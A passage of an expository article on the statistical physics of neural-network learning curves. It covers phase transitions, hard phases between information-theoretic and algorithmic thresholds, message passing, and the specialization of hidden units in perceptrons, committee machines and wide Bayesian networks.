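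The shape of a bound can depend heavily on the approximations behind it. *Examples of learning curves from a modified VC-formalism* (Kowalczyk, Szymanski and colleagues, 1995) adds error shells to the theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Changing one parameter, which describes how the patterns of mistakes are spread over the shells, produces bounds that range from a gradual 1/m decline, where m is the number of examples, to a sudden drop. The paper also works out the true curve for a perceptron with two inputs and continuous weights. The worst hypothesis that fits m examples has an average error of 1.5/(m + 1), which declines without a jump.

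Some true learning curves do jump, however. Haussler and colleagues showed how to construct, for almost any entropy curve, a learning problem whose error closely follows the shape of the bound. In their construction, a hypothesis with error ε agrees with the target on a fraction 1 − 2ε of the inputs. On the rest it is a parity function, whose answer depends on whether a chosen group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. True learning curves can therefore show both two jumps and shadowing, although the problems that produce them here are artificial.

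Learning can also jump when the weights are continuous. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, gives a simple example in which each input has 99 features of pure noise and one feature equal to the correct answer (+1 or −1) divided by 100. The error of a standard linear classifier changes abruptly at 100 examples. With fewer examples, many weight settings fit the answers exactly, and the classifier uses the one with the smallest weights, which relies on the large noisy features. With 100 or more, the noise can no longer fit the answers, so the classifier has to use the small informative feature. The review also notes doubts about whether jumps in bounds carry over to actual learning curves.

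### Two targets for the same learner

Haussler and colleagues also analysed learning a conjunction, a problem simple enough to check by hand. A conjunction is a rule such as "x₂ and x₅ and x₉", which is true when all the listed variables are true. With N variables there are 2^N conjunctions, one for each possible list. The inputs are random, with each variable true half the time.

Suppose first that the target is true for every input, which makes it the conjunction with an empty list. An example in which x₅ is false then rules out every conjunction that contains x₅, because the correct answer is still "true". Each example eliminates about half of the remaining variables in this way. A particular variable survives m examples with probability 2^(−m), so the probability that all N are gone is

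(1 − 2^(−m))^N.

Learning is complete after about log₂N examples, as the table shows for two problem sizes. Before then, a learner that fits all its examples may still be wrong half the time if one variable survives, and 97 per cent of the time if five do.

| Examples compared with log₂N | m for N = 1,024 | m for N = 1,048,576 | Chance that all variables are eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 fewer | 8 | 18 | 2% |
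| Equal | 10 | 20 | 37% |
| 2 more | 12 | 22 | 78% |
| 4 more | 14 | 24 | 94% |

The bounds that don't use the shells also lead to perfect generalization here, but only after a number of examples proportional to N, which for the larger problem is on the order of a million instead of about 20.

The target can also be the rule that is false for every input, which Haussler and colleagues include among the hypotheses. A conjunction of i variables is then wrong only when all i are true, so its error is 2^(−i). Single variables, with an error of 1/2, are again eliminated after about log₂N examples. But pairs, with an error of 1/4, last until about 4.8 log₂N examples, triples until about 15.6 log₂N, and groups of four until about 43 log₂N. The error bound halves at each of these steps, which grow further apart. With α now standing for m/log₂N, the overall trend is proportional to (ln α)/α, which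 is a power law apart from the logarithm. The hypotheses and inputs are the same as before, so the change of target alone replaces a sudden completion of learning with a long, slow decline in error. In the ±1 perceptron, by contrast, every teacher gives the same curve.

Both results concern the worst hypothesis that still fits the examples, so a learner's error also depends on which of the remaining hypotheses it chooses. A learner that picks the shortest conjunction that fits is correct on the always-true target from the start, and its error on the always-false target follows the slow decline. A learner that keeps every variable not yet ruled out jumps on the always-true target and is almost never wrong on the always-false one, even before it has seen much data.

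### The choice of axis

The table for the always-true target also shows that sharpness depends on the units of the horizontal axis. Plotted against the number of examples, the curve for the larger problem is the smaller problem's curve moved ten examples to the right. The curve gets no steeper as N grows, so by this measure it is a crossover. If the horizontal axis is m/log₂N instead, the rise from 2 to 78 per cent runs from 0.8 to 1.2 for the smaller problem and from 0.9 to 1.1 for the larger one. As N grows, the rise narrows to a step at 1, which is a phase transition.

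The transition can't be seen when error is plotted against the usual load, m/N, the ratio of examples to weights. Learning finishes at a load of about 0.01 for the smaller problem and 0.00002 for the larger one, so in the thermodynamic limit the error is zero at every load above zero. Solvable models usually hold this ratio fixed, as the overview *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes, but this is the right scale only for problems that need a number of examples proportional to N. Haussler and colleagues therefore leave the scale open in their theory and regard finding it as a large part of the work. Researchers who test networks of several sizes also have to choose a scale.

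The perceptron itself needs a different scale when nearly all of its weights are zero. Niles-Weed and Zadik (2021), in *It was "all" for "nothing"*, studied a teacher with N weights of which k are 1 and the rest 0, where k is a vanishing share of N. They proved that the transition lies at

n* = k log₂(N/k)

examples. With a million weights and k = 100, this is about 1,330 examples, or 0.0013 per weight. Below n*, in the limit of large N, even the best possible estimate of the teacher's weights is no better than one that ignores the data. Above n*, it is almost perfect. They found the same behaviour in group testing, where laboratories test pooled samples to find k infected people among N. A pool tests positive if it contains at least one infected person, so the task amounts to learning an "or" of k variables. When half of the tests come back positive, the critical number is again k log₂(N/k).

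For these problems, a bound obtained by counting survivors does imply a real jump. Singling out k weights among N takes roughly k log₂(N/k) bits, and a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit. Counting survivors shows that slightly more than n* examples are enough to identify the teacher, so almost every answer must have supplied nearly a full bit. An answer supplies that much only if the student could not predict it, so the student's predictions must have stayed close to chance until just before the threshold. In the ordinary ±1 perceptron, the student begins to predict the answers much earlier, which is why the threshold is above one example per weight.

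## The gap between having enough data and finding the rule

Above a load of 1.245, only the teacher's weights fit every example, so a computer that tried all 2^N weight settings would find them. That search is feasible only for the smallest networks. Practical methods search in other ways and can fail at loads where the data already determine the rule.

A student that changes one weight at a time fails because it gets stuck in the metastable state. In the high-temperature limit, when the two states have equal free energy, escaping takes on the order of e^(0.055N) attempts. Doubling the number of weights therefore squares the waiting time, from about 60,000 attempts for 200 weights to 3.6 billion for 400. More examples shorten the wait, until the metastable state vanishes at x = 2.08.

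The information-theoretic threshold is the load at which unlimited computation could recover the rule. The algorithmic threshold is the load at which a particular method recovers it in a reasonable time, usually one that grows no faster than a fixed power of N. Researchers call the range between the two thresholds a hard phase.

### A proof with two thresholds

In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, posted in 2017, Jean Barbier, Florent Krzakala and three colleagues proved that the replica method's results for the perceptron are correct. A generalized linear model computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function, possibly with noise. In the perceptron, that function returns the sum's sign. The theorem gives the free energy and the lowest achievable generalization error for random inputs, in the limit where the numbers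 of examples and weights grow in a fixed ratio. It assumes that the student knows the function and the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn. The proof gradually transforms the learning problem into many separate problems, each with a single weight observed through noise, and tracks how the free energy changes.

With ±1 weights, the best possible student generalizes perfectly above a load of about 1.249, but according to the same paper, an efficient method called approximate message passing does so only above about 1.493. The value 1.493 had already appeared as a spinodal point in an earlier replica calculation, but with no algorithmic interpretation.

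There is no gap when learning is smooth. Barbier and colleagues also studied teachers in which some weights are zero and the rest follow a bell curve. For these teachers, the best achievable error falls without a transition, and message passing reaches it at every load.

### How message passing works

For each weight, approximate message passing keeps a number between −1 and +1, which is the probability that the weight is +1 minus the probability that it is −1. All these numbers are zero before the algorithm uses any data, so it initially treats both signs as equally likely.

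In each pass, the method first uses the current numbers to predict the weighted sum for every example and compares the prediction with the label. A label that the prediction made nearly certain has little effect, while a surprising label is evidence for the weight signs that would have made it more likely. The method then adds up this evidence for each weight across all the examples and updates the weight's number.

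The algorithm must not count the same evidence twice. If an example has pushed a weight towards +1, the weight's new value will make that example look better explained, although the algorithm has learned nothing new. The older method, belief propagation, avoids this by storing a separate message for every pair of weight and example, and leaving out of each message whatever its recipient contributed. With 1,000 weights and 1,500 examples, that means 1.5 million pairs. Gabrié and colleagues explain that the approximate version needs quantities only for individual weights and examples, 2,500 in all. It uses a correction term to remove the double counting.

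In a very large network, a short calculation called state evolution predicts the result of every pass. Let q be the average product of the method's numbers and the teacher's weights. For ±1 weights, one pass changes q to

q_new = average of tanh(r + √r z), with r = α G(q),

where z is a random number from the standard bell curve. The quantity r measures how strongly all the examples together bear on one weight. The function G starts at 2/π when q = 0 and grows without limit as q approaches 1, because what the method already knows helps it to interpret the examples. Starting from q = 0 and repeating the step gives these end points, where the overlap R equals √q.

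| Load α | Final overlap R | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.85 | 17.5% |
| 1.4 | 0.89 | 15% |
| Just below 1.493 | 0.95 | 11% |
| 1.6 | 1 | 0 |

The process can stop at exactly those values of q where the free energy has zero slope. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) explains that message passing settles at the stopping point closest to its uninformed start, even if a better one exists further on. In the ±1 perceptron, this stopping point disappears at a load of 1.493. At a load of 1.6, message passing slows down as it passes where the stopping point used to be, then reaches the teacher. The run takes fewer than twenty passes, however large the network is.

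### How fundamental the second threshold is

The figure of 1.493 applies only to message passing. Barbier and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that beats message passing in the hard phase and are inclined to conjecture that none exists. They also describe older work that found metastable states up to a load of at least 1.628 and guessed that Gibbs sampling would not reach perfect generalization below that load. If so, a student trained by random trial changes needs about 30 per cent more examples than the information-theoretic minimum.

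The size of the gap depends strongly on the rule. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, studied perceptrons with ±1 weights whose output flips back and forth as the weighted sum increases. As the flips become more closely spaced, the information-theoretic threshold falls towards one example per weight, the lowest possible, while the number of examples per weight that message passing needs rises without limit.

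A simpler rule from the same paper, the reversed wedge perceptron, shows where the difficulty comes from. It gives an ordinary perceptron's answer when the weighted sum, scaled to a variance of 1, exceeds a constant γ in magnitude, and the opposite answer otherwise. In an ordinary perceptron, the average of all inputs labelled +1 points towards the teacher's weights, which gives message passing a starting point. The reversed answers weaken this signal and cancel it at γ = √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18. When γ is a small distance d from that value, message passing needs about 0.68/d examples per weight, or roughly 68 when d is 0.01. Simulations with 5,000 weights agreed with the predicted thresholds.

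An efficient method can sometimes succeed despite a metastable state. Benedetti and colleagues give the example of XOR-SAT, a puzzle in which each clue specifies whether a small group of unknown bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The metastable state lasts until the number of clues per bit grows as a power of N. But the clues are linear equations, so Gaussian elimination, which solves such equations one variable at a time, finds the answer quickly without searching the landscape.

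### Isolated solutions

Below the information-theoretic threshold, a student can still look for a solution, meaning a weight setting that fits all its examples. Researchers have studied this task mostly with random labels, where there is no rule to recover and solutions exist up to a load of about 0.833.

Almost all solutions are isolated, which means that moving from one to the next requires changing a sizeable share of the weights at once. The teacher is an example. Suppose it has 10,000 weights and has labelled 5,000 inputs. Changing a single weight alters the answer to 0.64 per cent of inputs, or about 32 of the 5,000, and the chance that it alters none is about e^(−32). With only 10,000 weights, it is practically certain that changing any one of them would cause a mistake.

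Gong and Li (2026) proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that typical solutions are isolated for random labels too, at every load where solutions exist. A typical solution has no other within a distance proportional to N, and the exceptions are at most a fraction e^(−c√N) of all solutions, where c is a positive constant. Physicists had predicted this for decades, and some saw it as the reason learning with ±1 weights is hard. A search that improves step by step has little to guide it towards an isolated solution.

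### Rare clusters that algorithms can reach

Several algorithms nevertheless find solutions easily. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, list four that handle random labels up to loads between 0.69 and 0.75, in a time almost proportional to the size of the input. To find out how, they took solutions that one of these algorithms had found for a network of 1,001 weights and moved from each at random to neighbouring solutions, changing one weight at a time. The walks reached distances proportional to N, the number of weights, which would have been impossible if the solutions had been isolated.

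They then repeated the replica calculation with extra weight on solutions that have many others nearby. They found dense clusters where nearly every weight setting at the core is a solution. These clusters hold such a small share of all solutions that they don't show up in the ordinary equilibrium average. The calculation depends on a simplifying assumption that breaks down at higher loads, but the walks and other numerical tests support its main result.

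The clusters also change the learning curve. Baldassi and colleagues found that when a teacher supplies the labels, solutions in the clusters make fewer mistakes on new examples than typical solutions do. A student trained by one of these algorithms therefore generalizes better than the Gibbs student of the equilibrium theory, even below the threshold. Gabrié and colleagues compare the clusters to the flat minima of networks with continuous weights, regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the training error. Experiments on deep networks consistently link flatness with better generalization.

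With a teacher, the clusters appear to break up at a load of about 1.1, and the calculation no longer finds them beyond about 1.2. This is consistent with the four algorithms failing at loads from about 1.0 to 1.5. Below that range they can reach a cluster, and above it message passing can use the examples to reach the teacher. The teacher is isolated at these higher loads too, so isolation alone does not make a solution hard to find. The difficulty depends on whether the examples give the algorithm information it can use to approach the solution from far away.

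A related obstacle is the overlap gap property, which holds when solutions can be close together or far apart but never at certain distances in between. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* explains that when this property holds, a large class of stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the examples change slightly, provably fails. As the examples are replaced little by little, such an algorithm's output also changes gradually, so at some point it would have to cross the missing distances. Benedetti and colleagues estimate that the gap opens near a load of 1.15 for the ordinary ±1 perceptron with a teacher, close to the point where the clusters break up, though they caution that their approximation is not exact.

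### What mathematicians have proved about the algorithms

The cluster explanation requires that algorithms cannot find the isolated solutions, and two papers from 2026 prove versions of this for random labels. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.84. A stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one.

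A limit of 0.84 still allows an algorithm to succeed four times in five. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, ruled this out for online algorithms, which fix the weights one at a time and never revise them. An online algorithm chooses the sign of each weight after seeing how the corresponding input component varies across all the examples. Once it has fixed most of the weights, at most one choice of the remaining signs can lead to an isolated solution. The algorithm would have to choose each of those signs correctly without seeing later components. Li and Schoenbach proved that the probability of success shrinks to zero as the network grows, even with unlimited computing time.

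Other work asks how far efficient algorithms can go with random labels. The table combines proofs with the simulations of Baldassi and colleagues.

| Method | Load up to which it finds solutions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes in several stages (1998) | 0.005 | Proof |
| Balancing method from discrepancy theory (2025) | 0.1 | Proof |
| Jo and Lee's online algorithm (2026) | 0.327 | Proof |
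| Search that favours dense regions (2015) | At least 0.65 | Simulation |
| The four algorithms above | 0.69 to 0.75 | Simulation |
| Unlimited search | 0.833 | Proof |

The proved figures have risen more than sixtyfold since 1998, partly because methods for analysing algorithms have improved. Simulations had reached higher loads years earlier. Jo and Lee also proved that no online algorithm can exceed 0.367. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) gives an exact limit for a broader class, the Lipschitz algorithms, whose output changes at most in proportion to any change in the input. The limit is the solution of an optimization problem about steering a random process. Li and Schoenbach expect a message-passing algorithm that attains this limit to work at higher loads than Jo and Lee's, but confirming this for the ±1 perceptron still requires solving that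 problem numerically.

### Jumps that depend on the algorithm

A sudden gain can therefore occur when a training method first has enough data to find the rule, even though the data were sufficient to determine it earlier. With the same teacher and the same stream of examples, exhaustive search learns the rule perfectly at a load of about 1.249 and message passing at 1.493. A student trained by random trial changes may need more than 1.628. All three learning curves jump, but only the jump for exhaustive search shows how much data the rule requires. A student can also improve suddenly with no new data if it leaves the metastable state during training.

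A better algorithm can move such a jump. Baldassi and colleagues compared simulated annealing with a modified version on the random-label problem. Standard simulated annealing makes random changes while slowly lowering the temperature. It targets the number of mistakes, and its running time grows exponentially with network size. The modified version targets the number of nearby solutions, estimated by belief propagation, and its running time was almost proportional to network size at loads up to at least 0.65. *The committee machine* (2018) finds a large hard phase in a two-layer network with many hidden units. It also reports that discovering hard phases in other problems spurred the development of algorithms that match the predicted thresholds.

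Ordinary neural networks can need far more data than either threshold. Barbier and colleagues tested a rule called the symmetric door, which answers +1 when the weighted sum is large in either direction and −1 when it is close to zero. They set the boundary so that both answers were equally common. The data determine this rule at a load of 1, and message passing learns it perfectly above 1.566. A standard network with two hidden layers, trained with Keras software, learned the rule only approximately, and it needed considerably more examples and many more training steps than message passing. Someone who saw only that network's learning curve would greatly overestimate how much data the rule requires.

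## How hidden units come to specialize

A perceptron can only divide its inputs with one flat boundary. Networks with hidden units between the inputs and the output can represent far richer rules, and they can also undergo a transition that a perceptron cannot. At low loads all the hidden units learn much the same thing, but at a higher load they specialize, each aligning with a different part of the rule. This change can be abrupt even when the weights vary continuously.

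### A committee with interchangeable members

The simplest network with hidden units is the committee machine. Each of its K hidden units is a perceptron with N weights of its own, and the output is the units' majority vote. Training adjusts only these KN weights. Kinzel points out that the training examples include the teacher committee's output but not the votes of its hidden units.

Swapping the weights of two hidden units leaves every output unchanged. A committee of three therefore has six equivalent arrangements, and a committee of 15 has about 1.3 trillion. A committee's equivalent arrangements all fit any given example equally well.

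With few examples, the equilibrium student stays symmetric, with every student unit having the same overlap with every teacher unit. The average of the teacher's K weight vectors has only N components, so the student can locate it with a number of examples proportional to N. A student whose units all partly align with that average already gets many answers right. To match each teacher unit individually, the student would have to determine all KN weights.

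The overlaps show which state a student is in. If the teacher has three weight vectors at right angles to one another, a student unit that points along their average has an overlap of 0.58 with each, the highest value that three equal overlaps can have. A specialized unit has an overlap near 1 with one teacher unit and near 0 with the other two.

Physicists describe the change from the unspecialized to the specialized state as symmetry breaking. Just as a magnet below its critical temperature points either up or down, a specialized student settles into one of the K! possible pairings of its K hidden units with the teacher's. The order parameter is the difference between a student unit's overlap with its paired teacher unit and its overlap with the others.

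### One unit after another

The pattern is easiest to follow when the rule is simpler than the student. Kinzel describes a 1992 calculation in which a committee machine with three hidden units learns from an ordinary perceptron. All weights are +1 or −1, and the training temperature is very high, so the control parameter is again the ratio of load to temperature. The order parameters are the overlaps R₁, R₂ and R₃ between each of the student's hidden units and the teacher's weight vector, and the overlaps between the hidden units themselves.

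At first the three overlaps are equal and grow together, and the error falls smoothly. Then one unit suddenly matches the teacher exactly, while the overlaps of the other two stay equal and imperfect. The committee now makes a mistake only when both of those units are wrong, so the error drops to a low value without reaching zero. If the two units were unrelated to the teacher and to each other, both would be wrong for a quarter of all inputs. If each instead had an overlap of 0.3 with the teacher, both would be wrong for about 15 per cent.

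With still more examples, a second unit matches the teacher and the error jumps to zero, because two correct votes out of three are a majority. The third unit's overlap with the teacher falls to zero at the same point. Its vote no longer affects the output, so all 2^N settings of its weights are equally good, and nearly all of them are unrelated to the teacher. A state with three matching units would be just as accurate, but its free energy is higher because it allows only one setting of the third unit's weights instead of 2^N.

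Both steps are first-order transitions, and the weights are discrete, as in the perceptron that jumps to perfect generalization. The new feature is the intermediate stage, where the units have different roles although nothing in the network or the data distinguishes them beforehand.

### Large committees jump with continuous weights

How a larger committee learns depends on whether its hidden units share inputs. Schwarze and Hertz (1992), in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine*, first considered a tree-like version, in which each hidden unit receives a separate part of the input. This version behaves much like a single perceptron. With continuous weights, its error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples per weight, and with ±1 weights, the error jumps to zero.

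The fully connected version, where every hidden unit receives the whole input, behaves differently. In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, Schwarze and Hertz solved it with the replica method for a student and a teacher with K hidden units each. They let N and K grow without limit but kept K much smaller than N.

Learning then has two stages on two different scales. While the number of examples is proportional to N, the student stays symmetric and its error levels off above zero. A short calculation gives a lower limit for this plateau. A single perceptron that points along the average of the teacher's weight vectors disagrees with a large committee on a fraction

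(1/π) arccos √(2/π) ≈ 0.21

of inputs, and a symmetric committee cannot do better. The second stage begins when the number of examples is proportional to KN, the number of weights. At a critical load the equilibrium state changes from symmetric to specialized, and the error drops discontinuously. With ±1 weights, every student unit then matches its teacher unit exactly. With continuous weights the match is close but imperfect, and the remaining error shrinks as a power of the load.

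A jump with continuous weights needs an explanation, since a perceptron with such weights improves smoothly. Let Δ be the extra overlap of each student unit with its own teacher unit. The outputs of two such units, each +1 or −1, have a correlation of

(2/π) arcsin Δ = (2/π)(Δ + Δ³/6 + …).

The first term brings no improvement, because the symmetric student already matches the average direction. The benefit of specializing therefore starts with the Δ³ term. Specializing also reduces the entropy by −½ ln(1 − Δ²), which is about Δ²/2 when Δ is small. At Δ = 0.01, this entropy loss is 300 times as large as Δ³/6. More examples multiply the benefit, but at any load the entropy loss is still larger when Δ is small enough. When Δ is close to 1, the benefit is large. The free energy thus has one minimum at Δ = 0 and, at high enough loads, another near Δ = 1, with a barrier between them.

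This also explains why the symmetric state stays metastable for arbitrarily large training sets. Hertz and Schwarze (1993) found this in *Generalization in large committee machines* using the annealed approximation, which averages Z instead of its logarithm, and the replica calculation confirmed it. Unlike the ±1 perceptron at high temperature, a large committee has no spinodal point. If training relies on random changes, the time it needs to escape the symmetric state grows exponentially with network size.

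Schwarze and Hertz checked the theory for ±1 weights against Monte Carlo simulations of committees with 99 inputs and 5 or 15 hidden units. The error in the symmetric state agreed well with the prediction. At low temperatures the students stayed in that state beyond the predicted transition, and they followed the prediction only at higher temperatures. The training error deviated from the theory, which indicates that the simple form of the replica calculation is not exact there.

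They also trained a smoother committee with a standard gradient method, to which the equilibrium theory does not apply. It had 45 inputs and three hidden units, and the units and the output all used the S-shaped tanh function instead of a yes-or-no vote. Averaged over 50 runs, the error first levelled off and then fell fairly smoothly to zero as the training set grew. The average was smooth because some runs remained in the symmetric state while others specialized and came close to the teacher. This experiment shows that the two states exist outside the theory, but a network with only three hidden units provides little evidence about how sharp the transition is in large networks.

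*The committee machine* later justified the replica results mathematically for committees with a fixed number of hidden units, under one technical assumption.

### Specialization without a jump

Specialization can be gradual or abrupt, depending on the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. The ridge in the free energy exists because the benefit of specializing starts at order Δ³. Yes-or-no units and tanh units have no Δ² term because reversing the sign of their input reverses the sign of their output.

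ReLU, the most common activation function today, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It does have a Δ² term, so the benefit and the cost of slight specialization are of the same order. Once the load is high enough for the benefit to exceed the cost, the symmetric valley disappears and Δ can grow from zero.

*Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) finds a continuous transition in a soft committee, whose output is the average of its units' activations instead of a vote. Above the critical load α_c, the order parameter grows in proportion to the square root of α − α_c. A magnet's magnetization grows in the same way just below its critical temperature. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) also reports a continuous transition when student and teacher have the same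 number of units. Below the critical load, each student unit's overlap with each teacher unit is only about 1/K in size, and the overlap curves have a kink at the critical load.

Two networks with the same architecture can learn the same kind of rule through different types of transition. Only the first-order type has a metastable state in which a student network could remain trapped.

### Perfect memory without generalization

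The parity machine shows the most extreme separation between fitting examples and learning a rule. Its hidden units are perceptrons too, but the machine's output is the product of their outputs. It is +1 if an even number of units output −1, and −1 otherwise. In the tree-like version that Kinzel describes, each of the K hidden units receives a separate group of the N inputs, and the teacher is a machine of the same kind.

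Below a critical load α, the student's error on new examples is exactly one half, the same as guessing. It still fits all its training examples, whose number is proportional to N, because it has enough adjustable weights to memorize them without acquiring any overlap with the teacher. At the critical load, the error jumps to a low value, and it then falls as 1/α.

Partial knowledge is nearly worthless in this machine. If each student unit disagrees with its teacher unit on a fraction e of inputs, the error of the whole machine is

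ε = ½[1 − (1 − 2e)^K].

| Overlap of each unit with its teacher unit | Error of a single perceptron | Error of a parity machine with three units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.468 | 0.4999 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.481 |
| 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.319 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.123 |

For three units and a small overlap R, the improvement over guessing is proportional to R³, and the loss of entropy is proportional to R². As in the large committee, the loss always outweighs the improvement when the alignment is slight. But here the student has no average direction to learn first, so its error stays at one half instead of levelling off at a lower value.

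The size of the set of rules predicts this curve poorly. Kinzel notes that the 1/α decline after the jump is the same for any number of hidden units, although the VC dimension grows without limit as units are added.

### Networks as wide as their input

Committee theories assume that the hidden units are few compared with the inputs. Practical networks often have hidden layers about as wide as the input, which makes the mathematics much harder because the usual method requires a small, fixed number of order parameters, such as the overlaps between student and teacher units. A committee of three has nine of these overlaps, while a network with 1,000 hidden units has a million.

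In 2025 a group around Jean Barbier, a co-author of the 2017 proof for the perceptron, found a way to reduce that number. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) treated networks with one hidden layer. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025; published in *Physical Review X* in 2026) extended the theory to several layers. Foffano, in *How AI Learns*, quotes Barbier as saying that the field had been "stuck upon" the problem for decades.

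The network with one hidden layer has d inputs and k hidden units. Its output is a number rather than a yes or no:

F(x) = (1/√k) Σ v_i σ(w_i·x/√d),

where w_i contains the input weights of hidden unit i, σ is the activation function, and v_i is the unit's output weight. The teacher has the same form, and a little random noise blurs its answers. The error is the mean squared difference from the teacher's answer without the noise.

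In the thermodynamic limit, d, k and the number of examples n all go to infinity, with fixed ratios

γ = k/d and α = n/d².

Here the load α is the number of examples divided by d², because the hidden layer has kd weights and kd is proportional to d². The number of examples per weight is α/γ. With d = 150 and k = 75, for instance, the hidden layer has 11,250 weights, and a load of α = 1 means 22,500 examples, or two per weight.

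The student is Bayes-optimal, meaning it knows the network's form, the noise level and the distribution of the teacher's weights, and makes the best possible use of the data. In the limit, the theory gives the same best error whether the student learns the k output weights or receives them in advance, because they are so few compared with the kd other weights.

To limit the number of order parameters, Barbier and colleagues assume that each student unit aligns with at most one teacher unit, and that all units with the same output weight behave alike. A single function Q(v), the typical overlap of units whose output weight is v, then replaces the table of overlaps. Another number measures how well the student has learned the quadratic part of the teacher's function.

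### Learning the quadratic part first

The quadratic part comes from splitting the activation function into simpler functions called Hermite polynomials. This makes the teacher's function a sum of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order terms. The linear term is a weighted sum of the inputs, the quadratic term contains products of two inputs, and the cubic term contains products of three. The table shows how many coefficients each term has when d = 150.

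| Part of the teacher's function | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| Linear | 150 |
| Quadratic | 11,325 |
| Cubic | 573,800 |

When the number of examples is proportional to d², the student can learn the linear term perfectly and the quadratic term partly. It has far too few examples to learn the cubic coefficients one by one. But the 11,250 hidden weights and 75 output weights determine all of these coefficients, so a student that recovers the hidden weights learns the cubic term and every higher term at the same time.

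Below a critical load α_sp, the student recovers none of the teacher's hidden weights. The best it can do is learn a quadratic approximation of the teacher, and the higher terms act as additional noise. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error is the same whether the teacher's hidden weights are ±1 or follow a bell curve. The student's weights still fit the quadratic term as a whole, although no hidden unit resembles a unit of the teacher.

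The shape of the learning curve in this phase depends on the activation function. With ReLU, the error declines as the student improves its quadratic approximation. With tanh there is no quadratic term, so the error stays constant as examples are added, then drops suddenly at the transition, α_sp.

### Strong units and shallow layers first

Above α_sp, hidden units start to align with individual units of the teacher. Units with large output weights align first because they affect the answers more, so their effect can be detected from fewer examples.

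Barbier and colleagues worked out a case with two transitions, in which the output weights take four values, ±1.34 and ±0.45, each for a quarter of the units. At the first transition, the units with the larger output weights align, and knowledge of the quadratic term also jumps. The units with the smaller output weights align at a higher load, around α = 5 with tanh. This second transition hardly changes the error, because a unit's contribution to the variance of the output is proportional to the square of its output weight, and the units with the smaller weights account for only 10 per cent of that variance.

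The hidden units specialize together in a single transition if all output weights are equal, but in an infinite sequence of transitions, one for each weight strength, if the weights follow a bell curve and the network is in the thermodynamic limit. Unequal output weights also make the first transition happen earlier and narrow the range of loads in which a metastable state coexists with the equilibrium state. A later section discusses how such a sequence can produce a smooth overall curve.

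In networks with two hidden layers, the first layer specializes before the second. In the theory's equations, the second layer's overlap with the teacher can become nonzero only if the first layer's overlap already has. In one example with output weights drawn from a bell curve, the second layer began to specialize near α = 2.8, after the first. Specialization then spread from the units with the largest output weights to the rest. With equal output weights, the second layer specialized more abruptly.

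The student can also learn part of the product of two layers' weight matrices before either layer specializes, just as it can learn part of the quadratic term in a network with one hidden layer. The product of the matrices describes how the inputs would reach the second layer if the first were linear.

For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues solved only a simplified version, where the activation function has no linear or quadratic term. All layers then specialize at the same load, but deeper layers overlap less with the teacher afterwards. Deeper teachers also require more examples per layer. The order from shallow to deep therefore appears as separate transitions in the network with two hidden layers, and as different degrees of alignment after a common transition in the simplified deeper networks.

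### Testing the predictions

Barbier and colleagues compared the theory with networks of d = 150 inputs and k = 75 hidden units, using both ReLU and tanh activations. To find the best achievable error, they sampled student weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores possible weight settings by simulating a ball that rolls over a landscape and gets occasional random pushes. The errors, averaged over ten teachers and training sets, followed the predicted curves.

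They also tested a random feature model, which keeps its first layer at random values and trains only the output weights. It had 33,750 output weights, about three times the total number of weights in the optimally trained network, but that network still did better. Once specialized, the network had adapted its hidden units to the rule, which the random feature model could not do with its fixed first layer.

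However, these Monte Carlo runs started close to the teacher's weights. They show that a specialized state with the predicted error exists, but a student without access to the teacher would have to reach it from a random start. The group tested whether four methods could do this.

| Method | How it works | Result for one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Samples continuous weights | From a random start, quickly learns the quadratic approximation, then stalls |
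| Metropolis–Hastings | Samples ±1 weights by random trial changes | Specializes only when started at the teacher |
| GAMP-RIE | Combines message passing with an estimate of the quadratic term | Reaches the best quadratic approximation and does not specialize |
| ADAM | Standard form of gradient descent | Stalls at the error of the quadratic approximation or at twice that error |

When the teacher's output weights were all equal or took only a few values, the time that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and ADAM needed to leave the plateau grew exponentially with d. The group suspects a hard phase like that of the ±1 perceptron, but the evidence comes from simulations at moderate sizes and is not a proof. When the output weights followed a bell curve, the tests were inconclusive about whether specialization was hard to reach.

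The theory also explains why ADAM with ReLU stalled at exactly twice the error of the average over many plausible students. A single student drawn at random from them has twice the squared error because its deviation from the average adds to the average's own error. The average of s independent students has (s + 1)/s times the error of the full average, which is 2 times for one student and 1.2 times for five. The group then used ADAM to train a student with 500 hidden units on a teacher with 100, and the error matched the prediction for an average of five students. The wider network thus came closer to the best quadratic approximation, but it did not specialize in any practical amount of time.

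In networks with two hidden layers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at α = 4 reached a metastable state in which the first layer had specialized and the second had not, as the theory predicts. Only a small network, with d = 50, specialized fully from a random start. ADAM stalled earlier, before either layer had specialized, and Barbier and colleagues do not know why the two methods differ. The plateaus in these runs resemble those that gradient training often shows, but an equilibrium theory can predict only their height.

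### What the theory takes for granted

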